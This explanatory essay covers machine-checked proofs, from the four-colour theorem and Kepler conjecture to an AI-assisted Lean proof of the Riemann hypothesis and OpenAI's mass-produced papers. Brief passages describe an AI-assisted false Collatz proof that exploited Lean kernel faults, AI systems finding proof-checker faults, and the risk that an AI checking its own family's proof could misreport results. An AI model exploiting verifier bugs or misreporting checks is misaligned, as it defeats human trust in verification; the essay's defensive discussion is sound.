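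Proving the program correct rules out programming mistakes that repeated runs would miss. The kernel, however, then has to run large calculations as well as apply rules of logic. The stored proof does not list the steps of the calculation, so anyone rechecking it has to run the calculation again.

The computer calculation, which had caused most of the controversy, was the easiest part to formalise and took a few months of part-time work. The basic theory of maps took a few years. Mathematicians usually rely on pictures to see, for example, which countries lie inside a ring, and Gonthier had to replace the pictures with exact definitions and proofs. The extra precision also helped with the discharging, where he proved that a simpler test was enough to show that a map contains a given configuration. This let him drop a more complicated test in the earlier program and the "folklore" result it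 relied on.

When Gonthier had finished most of this work, he had a theorem about "hypermaps", abstract structures made of points and three functions that link them. To see that it was the four-colour theorem, a reader would have had to understand 5,000 lines of sometimes obscure definitions and mathematics. He therefore also proved a version about ordinary maps in the plane, whose statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

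People can compare these lines with what they mean by a map. A region is a connected open set, meaning it is in one piece and does not include its own border. A corner is a point on the edge of at least three regions. Two regions are adjacent if their edges share a point that is not a corner, so opposite slices of a pie are not adjacent. If Gonthier had accidentally defined "adjacent" so that no two regions ever were, one colour would have been enough for every map. Coq would have accepted a proof of that theorem too, because a kernel checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement, not whether the statement matches what its author meant.

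### The referees who could not finish

Thomas Hales turned to formal proof because referees had given up checking his earlier proof of the Kepler conjecture. The astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales announced his proof in 1998. With help from his student Samuel Ferguson, he had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of cases and used computers to show that none is denser than the pyramid.

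A program that colours maps only has to handle a finite number of possibilities, which it can do exactly. Hales's programs had to compare real numbers, which computers usually round, so he had them calculate an upper and a lower limit for each quantity. If one quantity lies between 0.741 and 0.743 and another between 0.738 and 0.740, the first is larger whatever their exact values are. Rounding is therefore harmless if the limits are right, but a referee has to check the limits too.

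The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, assigned twelve referees to the proof. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but were too exhausted to finish certifying it. The figure described how confident they felt, since nobody had measured how often proofs that survive four years of refereeing turn out to be wrong. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

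By then Hales had begun a formal proof, which he and a large team completed in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. They did most of it in HOL Light, whose kernel is about 500 lines long. The formal proof reduced the referees' remaining doubt about the steps to doubt about a much smaller amount of software and about how the parts of the proof fitted together. The team had checked one part, a long list of possible arrangements, in another proof assistant, Isabelle, so people had to make sure that the statement of that part meant the same in both systems. The computers also checked many of the inequalities in separate runs, so no single run of the kernel produced the entire theorem.

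### What people still had to read

Readers of the formal proof still have to decide whether its final statement is Kepler's conjecture. Oranges do not appear in it, and neither does the word "density". It says that for every packing of spheres of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of sphere centres within a distance r of a fixed point is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

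A reader can recognise the conjecture in this by dividing by r³. The result is roughly the share of the large ball that the spheres fill, because a sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius. It is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the term with c allows for spheres near the ball's surface. As the ball grows, c/r shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches π/√18, the 74% that the pyramid achieves. A person can work through this in a few minutes, whereas the twelve referees could not finish checking the proof in four years.

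For the four-colour theorem, a reader has to compare about 140 of the 60,000 lines with the ordinary meaning of "map". These lines are the human-readable intermediary, and they work better than most intermediaries that scientists use. A careful reader who follows up the definitions in the formal statement can learn exactly what the kernel has accepted, whereas an image of a black hole can be wrong in ways that nobody sees by looking at it.

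Gonthier and Hales's team, rather than Coq and HOL Light, supplied the overall arguments for the two theorems. They also chose the definitions and spent years translating ordinary mathematics into formal steps. According to Hales, AI systems became able to do much of that translation in 2026.

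## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Many people regarded the Riemann hypothesis as the most important open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had made with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and no readable paper came with it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Alpöge at first said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and the real figure is about 60,000.

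The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up after about four years. Alpöge's proof is far longer, but the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified it within a day without reading it. Computers checked the steps, so people only had to judge whether the final theorem correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one line in Lean.

### The claim about prime numbers

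Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the real distribution stays close to this prediction. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees that this error is less than about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar guarantee for numbers too large for anyone ever to count the primes below them.

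In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors with the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and can be plotted as a point on a plane. The sum settles on a finite value only where the real part is greater than 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) uses the standard definition for the other points, in which zeta is the only holomorphic function that agrees with the sum wherever the sum works. "Holomorphic" means smooth in a strict sense that leaves no choice about how to extend the function. This definition gives zeta a value everywhere except at s = 1.

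The zeta function is zero at every negative even number. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros because they are easy to find. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the error in estimates of the number of primes up to x grow roughly like x^0.6 instead of x^0.5.

### One line that people can read

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a guide to judging Lean proofs written by AI systems, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking whether the formal statement means the same as the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it does so without exploiting a fault in Lean.

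*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, points out that Lean cannot determine what the author meant, so people have to answer the first question. Computers can do most of the work on the last three questions.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. The table lists the parts of that statement.

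| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if zeta is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half. |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one condition at a time and uses Lean to prove what changes. Without the condition that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2 and the real part of −2 is not one half. These numbers are written as −2(`n + 1`) in the condition, which starts at −2 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, as in many textbooks, the list would start at −4, and −2 would be a counterexample.

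The formal statement excludes s = 1, where zeta has no value, because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll's construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so their zeta function has a mathematically meaningless value of about −0.977 at s = 1. Although Loeffler is an expert and the statement is one line long, the version he first announced did not exclude s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, that version would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Because the value is not 0, the versions with and without the condition are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

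The 1/2 also needs care, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which would make 1/2 equal to 0. Here it means one half because it is set equal to the real part of s, which is a real number.

A reader also has to be sure that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it is holomorphic away from 1 and that it agrees with the sum wherever the sum converges, and only one function has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll also report a Lean proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. This works somewhat like a known-answer test, because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, and badly wrong definitions would probably have blocked its proof.

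Alpöge's release proves four more statements. One restates the hypothesis for zeta, and three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply the terms of the zeta sum by a repeating pattern of numbers. These three come from the release itself, so fewer people had looked at them before. Two of them say that if such a function has a zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1, the real part is one half. The word "strictly" is essential. The simplest pattern keeps the odd terms and drops the even ones, which gives

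1/1^s + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + … = (1 − 2^(−s)) ζ(s)

The factor in brackets is zero at s = 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), which has real part 0. If the author had typed ≤ instead of <, the statement covering all these functions would have been false.

### Statements that are harder to check

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any attempted proof of it, but still compiles the statement because it checks only that the statement is well formed.

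A mistake like this does little lasting harm, since everyone who tries to prove the statement will fail. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the real theorem are more dangerous, as in the earlier example where no two countries on a map count as adjacent, so one colour is enough. A finished proof is good evidence that no mistake has made the statement false, but it doesn't help rule out a mistake that has made the statement trivial.

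This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries: some infinite families, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in the autumn of 2026. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so the library had to define them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

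That evidence can reveal only definitions that leave out a real group. If the library defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem that the list is complete would be false and nobody could prove it. But a definition could also be too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. To rule this out, somebody has to read the 5,600 lines or test them another way. For example, people could have Lean prove that each sporadic group has the right number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest.

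Buzzard's other example is a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. That statement needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. By comparison, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis needs little more than complex numbers and one function, and experts had gone over both years before anyone had a proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the release, shows that all the release's claims are in just two of its 175,187 files.

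### Compiling, comparing and rechecking

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests. One test concerns the statement, and for this the certificate relies on the earlier vetting of Mathlib's line. The other three concern the code. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes in detail the checks he ran at MIT.

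All 175,187 files compiled without an error. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that this takes 21 hours on a powerful rented server. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Compiling can be an obstacle in itself. Earlier in the year, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's last theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

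Sutherland also listed the axioms that the theorems depend on. Lean lets authors add axioms, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. The file would compile, but the extra axiom would appear in the list. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat different expressions, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. Sutherland then compared the copy of Mathlib used in his build with the official one and found all 8,322 files identical, so nobody had altered the definition of zeta.

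The community next checked whether the code proves the right statement. A Lean author can redefine names and symbols, and a reader could easily miss such a change in 17 million lines. The community therefore made a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two independent programs compared this file, and the definitions it relies on, with the theorems at the end of Alpöge's code, and both found that the two versions matched.

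Finally, several kernels checked the proof. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious author could use these to interfere with the check. To avoid this, people first exported the proof as plain data, a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains definitions and proof steps but nothing that can run. Sutherland had these results by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
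|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Every compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s, on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s, on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every compiled file | Accepted all, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file, but it had finished by the next afternoon. The certificate lists the kernel and con-ron among the checkers that accepted the export. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate set of checks on servers at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

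Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from Anthropic, so an AI from the same family that wrote the proof also helped to test it. If it had misreported the results, it could have misled both of them in the same way. Other people can easily check the proof without relying on the AI's reports, because the logs and the exported proof are public, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can run con-leche on the file in a few minutes.

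### Who checks the checker

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof exploited a fault in the kernel. Another user soon reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could have proved anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

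The disproof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. The two programs accepted it because of unrelated faults. Lean's kernel did not inspect one part of certain definitions. Nanoda inspected that part but left out a different test, and the disproof happened to contain something in that part that only the missing test would have caught. Nanoda had this fault only in a version that was a week out of date, so the current version would have rejected the disproof.

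A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had copied the design of the faulty part. Comparing the two programs' results would therefore not have revealed the fault. Similarly, two ways of preparing a cell for the microscope can produce the same artefact if both use the same chemical.

De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work, because it took two separate faults to fool two of them. This is fair for honest mistakes, which will rarely get past two checkers with unrelated faults. But someone who looks for faults can build a proof that uses both. Microscopists do not have this problem, because the cells they study do not search for weaknesses in their methods. Kumar believed that the timing of the two faults was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of the one in nanoda.

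Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the most thorough checks for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) thinks the danger is so far theoretical, since he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked. But AI systems had become very good at finding such faults, and in the summer of 2026 people found several in Lean and other proof assistants.

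Breitner wanted a checker that had been proved reliable. Over the following months he supervised Claude while it wrote con-leche and a proof that con-leche is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction.

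This removes a class of programming mistakes, but the guarantee rests on some assumptions. One is that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so people always have to assume something. Another is that the proof about con-leche is correct. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and faults in that kernel had prompted the work. Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a running program, could also contain a fault. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, creating con-ron, and then proved in Lean that con-ron follows the same checking method. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's.

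Lean's kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accepted the Riemann proof. Con-leche's approval would be weak evidence on its own, because Claude helped to write the Riemann proof, con-leche and the proof that con-leche is consistent. But Lean's kernel and nanoda both existed before con-leche. For the theorem to be unproved, the proof's code would have to exploit a different fault in each checker, even though people and AI systems had spent months searching for such faults and fixing the ones they found. The remaining doubt is very small, probably much smaller than for most long proofs in journals.

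### Correct but unexplained

Tymoczko complained in 1979 that nobody could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, but Appel and Haken could at least explain their strategy. When Alpöge released his code, not even he understood the whole argument. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof in that state.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede give the fullest philosophical version of this complaint in *After Math* (2026), which responds to an earlier case in which OpenAI used AI to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use on other problems. In the past people rarely had to choose between them, because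 nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain, but they call it an answer and not yet a solution.

De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have a special place in mathematics because they give people reasons that do not depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians do trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a related worry in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but says that this is "basically an appeal to authority".

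This part of the objection seems too strong. A sceptic with a large enough computer can download the exported proof and run a checker on it, without taking the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. She has to rely on the checker, but people can read its code and understand what it does at each step, even if they could never follow all the steps. Burge's defence of computer proofs, that a machine can carry out a person's own reasoning, requires this kind of understanding. His defence fits the checking of the proof well, but not its discovery. Most people will never run the checker and will rely on authority, as they do for most of the human proofs they accept. One reader of Calegari's blog made this point about the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted although nobody understands the whole proof. The comparison is imperfect, because each part of that proof had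 been understood by somebody.

The other part of the objection, that an explanation is missing, is true, and Buzzard agreed with it a few days after the release. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People disagree about how much this matters and whether Alpöge should have waited.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, thinks Conrad's criticism belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In his view, Alpöge discovered the proof almost literally, as if he had found the right book in an infinite library, and now everyone can try to read it. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. He tells his own students that understanding is the goal, so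 he does not really disagree with De Toffoli and Duede about what mathematics is for. But he thinks the understanding can come after the proof, and writes that "now the work on RH can begin."

Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further than De Toffoli and Duede. They argue that a proof can have value for our knowledge without being formally correct, and that formal correctness is not enough for it to have that value. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for the second claim. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the "if". People can read their proofs, which lacked only the knowledge that the hypothesis is true, and a proof that nobody understands can supply that knowledge. Mathematicians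 will still need the ideas in the proof to develop methods for proving similar theorems about other functions.

An intelligible argument without a formal check has the opposite weakness to the 17 million lines, which people knew were right but could not read. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted such an argument, a draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as 940 pages long and written by a person. People could read it, but they did not know whether it was right. Within hours, readers who used AI models to examine it reported problems. Calegari doubted the proof, but he did not take these reports at face value, because AI models often raise serious-sounding objections to errors that an author can easily fix. De Toffoli and Duede say that a grand idea with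 an incomplete proof can block progress as much as an unreadable proof can.

Their objection therefore gives no reason to doubt the theorem, and they don't claim that it does. The proof will become more than an "answer" only if people can extract an explanation from it.

### What people have extracted so far

They made quick progress with the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide published online soon after the release, divides the argument into three steps. The first concerns certain sums over the prime numbers, which measure how far the primes depart from their expected distribution. The proof shows that, in stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out, a suitable combination of these sums stays below a bound slightly above x^0.5.

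The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line would make the error exceed the ceiling. A zero with a real part of 0.6, for instance, would contribute a term that grows like x^0.6, which is too big for large x. The third step uses a symmetry of the nontrivial zeros. If one has a real part of 0.4, for example, it has a partner with a real part of 0.6. Since there are no zeros to the right of the line, there are no nontrivial zeros to the left.

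Mathematicians have long understood the second and third kinds of step, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the ceiling. The ceiling is the difficult part. The proof obtains it through chains of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. A chain has about √x links, or about a thousand when x is a million.

Rubinstein has tried to turn the Lean proof into something a number theorist could read. By 22 November he had written a 265-page draft with the help of three AI systems. It covers only the zeta function and uses classical language as far as possible. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the later part of the argument but has to rely on the Lean code for some of its starting points.

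Other people worked on the code itself. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Mathlib. Volunteers wrote a program to delete everything the theorems do not use, but it could remove only about 8%, and what was left would not compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. The shorter has about 76,000 lines and compiles on an ordinary computer in an hour or two, while the longer has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the shorter edition, and all accepted it.

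The new code states the theorems in the same words as the original, but it uses a different version of Mathlib, in which some definitions have changed. *The Twenty Lines* quotes Sutherland's warning that nobody on his team had formally checked that the two versions of the statements are equivalent. This is unlikely to matter for the Riemann hypothesis, because both versions of the line are readable and each has its own proof.

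Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But he gets this by scaling down 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge had made up. With the figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because each line of the short edition contains as much as could fit, and an explanation for people would need to put less in each line.

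Some mathematicians think that writing formal proofs is a way to understand mathematics. Filippo Nuccio, who helps to maintain Mathlib, argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem supports him, since making every step exact led Gonthier to a simpler argument. But the person or program that does the formalising gains this understanding. Claude did most of the formalising here, and only one of the original files contained any comments.

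The mathematician Terence Tao had argued a few months earlier that his colleagues should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for what he calls digesting proofs, which means explaining and refereeing them, and eventually finding the "right proof rather than its first proof". According to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach, and guessed that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050. He had also suggested that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. As far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, which should make it easier for specialists to learn.

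Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. That may be too pessimistic, since the code shrank by more than 99% in five days. But shorter code, though easier to check, is not necessarily easier to understand. Nobody has yet published a full proof of the ceiling on the prime sums that a person could follow without the Lean files.

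## Research papers written by AI systems

Dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds went to hear a talk about it. Few results from AI systems get so much attention. On 6 October 2026, six weeks before that proof appeared, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an internal AI model had written. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and that the papers deal with 372 of them. OpenAI says the papers fully solve 63% of those 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

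Some of the results were major. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, where mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed this result, because the hypothesis implies it. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other papers from the same release, so a mistake in either could undermine it, and nobody had confirmed them four days after the release.

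### What the Lean code covers

Counts of the papers with Lean code differ. Buzzard, writing on Xena, says around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Other writers put the number of verified papers at 162. People may have counted different things, or counted on different days, since OpenAI planned to keep adding code.

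Buzzard also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main result, and so does not check it. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. By mid-November nobody had systematically checked the code against his four questions for Lean proofs, although he saw no reason to expect failures.

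OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call this normal for mathematics at this level. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is unsurprising because Lean's kernel would normally have rejected the wrong sign.

### The shortage of readers

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They build on a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, in which they opposed attempts to prove formally that programs are correct. They described a proof as a message from one person to others, and argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. In their view, formal proofs of programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, so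 they could never be trusted in the same way.

Their new paper also argues that an AI system can write another paper at almost no cost, but mathematicians have no more time to read than before. If a company publishes hundreds of papers at once, mathematicians must either neglect their own research to sort through them or leave the good ones unread.

DeMillo and Lipton also doubt that Lean removes much of the work. They point out that somebody still has to check the definitions, and give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

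V − E + F = 2

Here V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. In 1750 Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took about a hundred more years to find a good one. The example partly works against the argument, because a definition that allowed picture frames would have made the claim false. Euler could not have proved it in Lean, and the failure might have led him to notice the problem.

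They are less convincing about the software. They say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the language model that produced it, but a kernel checks the steps the same way no matter who wrote them. They also say that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted a false Collatz proof because the two programs shared weaknesses, whereas de Moura traced the failure to two unrelated faults. Their better point is that a contradiction in a shared library would undermine all the work that depends on it, and few people read the libraries that AI systems now write.

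Finally, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a perfect but unreadable proof would be. In their view, it conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. That bit can matter a great deal, as it did for the hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. They anticipate this objection and answer that these conditional theorems were valid anyway. That is true, but a theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, the error is small" did not establish how large the error in counting primes actually is.

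One proposed test for AI companies is to present a result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for talks. A company could choose one result and send someone to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. This would be a good way to find out whether anybody understands the proof, but a subtle mistake could easily go unnoticed in a short talk.

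### Replies to DeMillo and Lipton

In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics as an outsider, answers the 1979 paper. He agrees that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process but thinks most of that process now happens before and after Lean checks the proof. People choose and vet the formal statement beforehand, and work out afterwards why the theorem is true. He divides a referee's job into judging whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. Lean does the first and part of the second.

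His own experience supports him. He submitted a paper of about 60 pages claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for an error, because proofs of this claim almost always contain one and few experts would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised him to formalise the argument in Lean, which he did over several months with AI coding agents. Lean confirmed many of the steps, but to formalise the last one he had to write down an assumption that his paper had not stated. He had shown that certain expressions were not squares of polynomials, and had assumed that their values were therefore never square numbers. This does not follow, because t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

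This is a good answer to the argument from scarce attention, because the reviewer spent very little time on the paper and the author did the work of finding the gap. DeMillo and Lipton themselves say that whoever produces a result should have to show that it deserves attention. Asking for a Lean proof first is one way to make authors show this, at least where the statement is short and the libraries already contain the definitions.

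*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) holds that a certificate from a proof checker establishes whether a statement is true, but the community decides "whether it is yet mathematics". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding central but disagrees with those who condemned OpenAI for releasing the papers. He expects that mathematicians who understood the papers' new ideas could use them in all sorts of ways. Some people began to recognise ideas in the papers within days. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

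*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) defends part of the 1979 argument with better evidence than the original offers. It compares two earlier OpenAI releases. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and the result soon entered the literature. In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a complete Lean proof. Four weeks later people were still arguing about one of them, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes.

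The statements of the August results were short but hard to check. They took up 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes for the proofs, and the Connes statement was 223 lines long. But they contained 218 definitions written specifically for them, many of which replaced definitions that Mathlib's experts had already vetted. To judge the Connes statement, a person must know the theory of von Neumann algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on somebody else's claim. In its own records, OpenAI described the code as "agent-reviewed". Some onlookers asked language models which side was right.

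Critics said that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi take no side in the dispute, but their account suggests that Lean had settled more of it than they acknowledge. They report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean's kernel has checked that the groups defined in the code have the property, and any remaining doubt must concern the other definitions.

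Careful people can also disagree about a statement that looks simple. In the formal version of Kepler's conjecture, the number c in the error term may be different for each packing of spheres. In 2017 a reader named Scharf objected that one value of c should work for all of them. The weaker version is enough for the classical conjecture, but checking the proof with a kernel could not settle which version should have been proved.

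A hypothetical example illustrates Kallel and El Louadi's general argument. If the experts in a field can spare 1,000 hours a year and judging one statement takes 20 hours, they can judge 50 results a year. The August results cost less than $2,000 each in computing, so $1 million would buy at least 500. Making the proofs cheaper or checking them faster would not let the experts judge more than 50 a year.

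### Findings that no proof checker can settle

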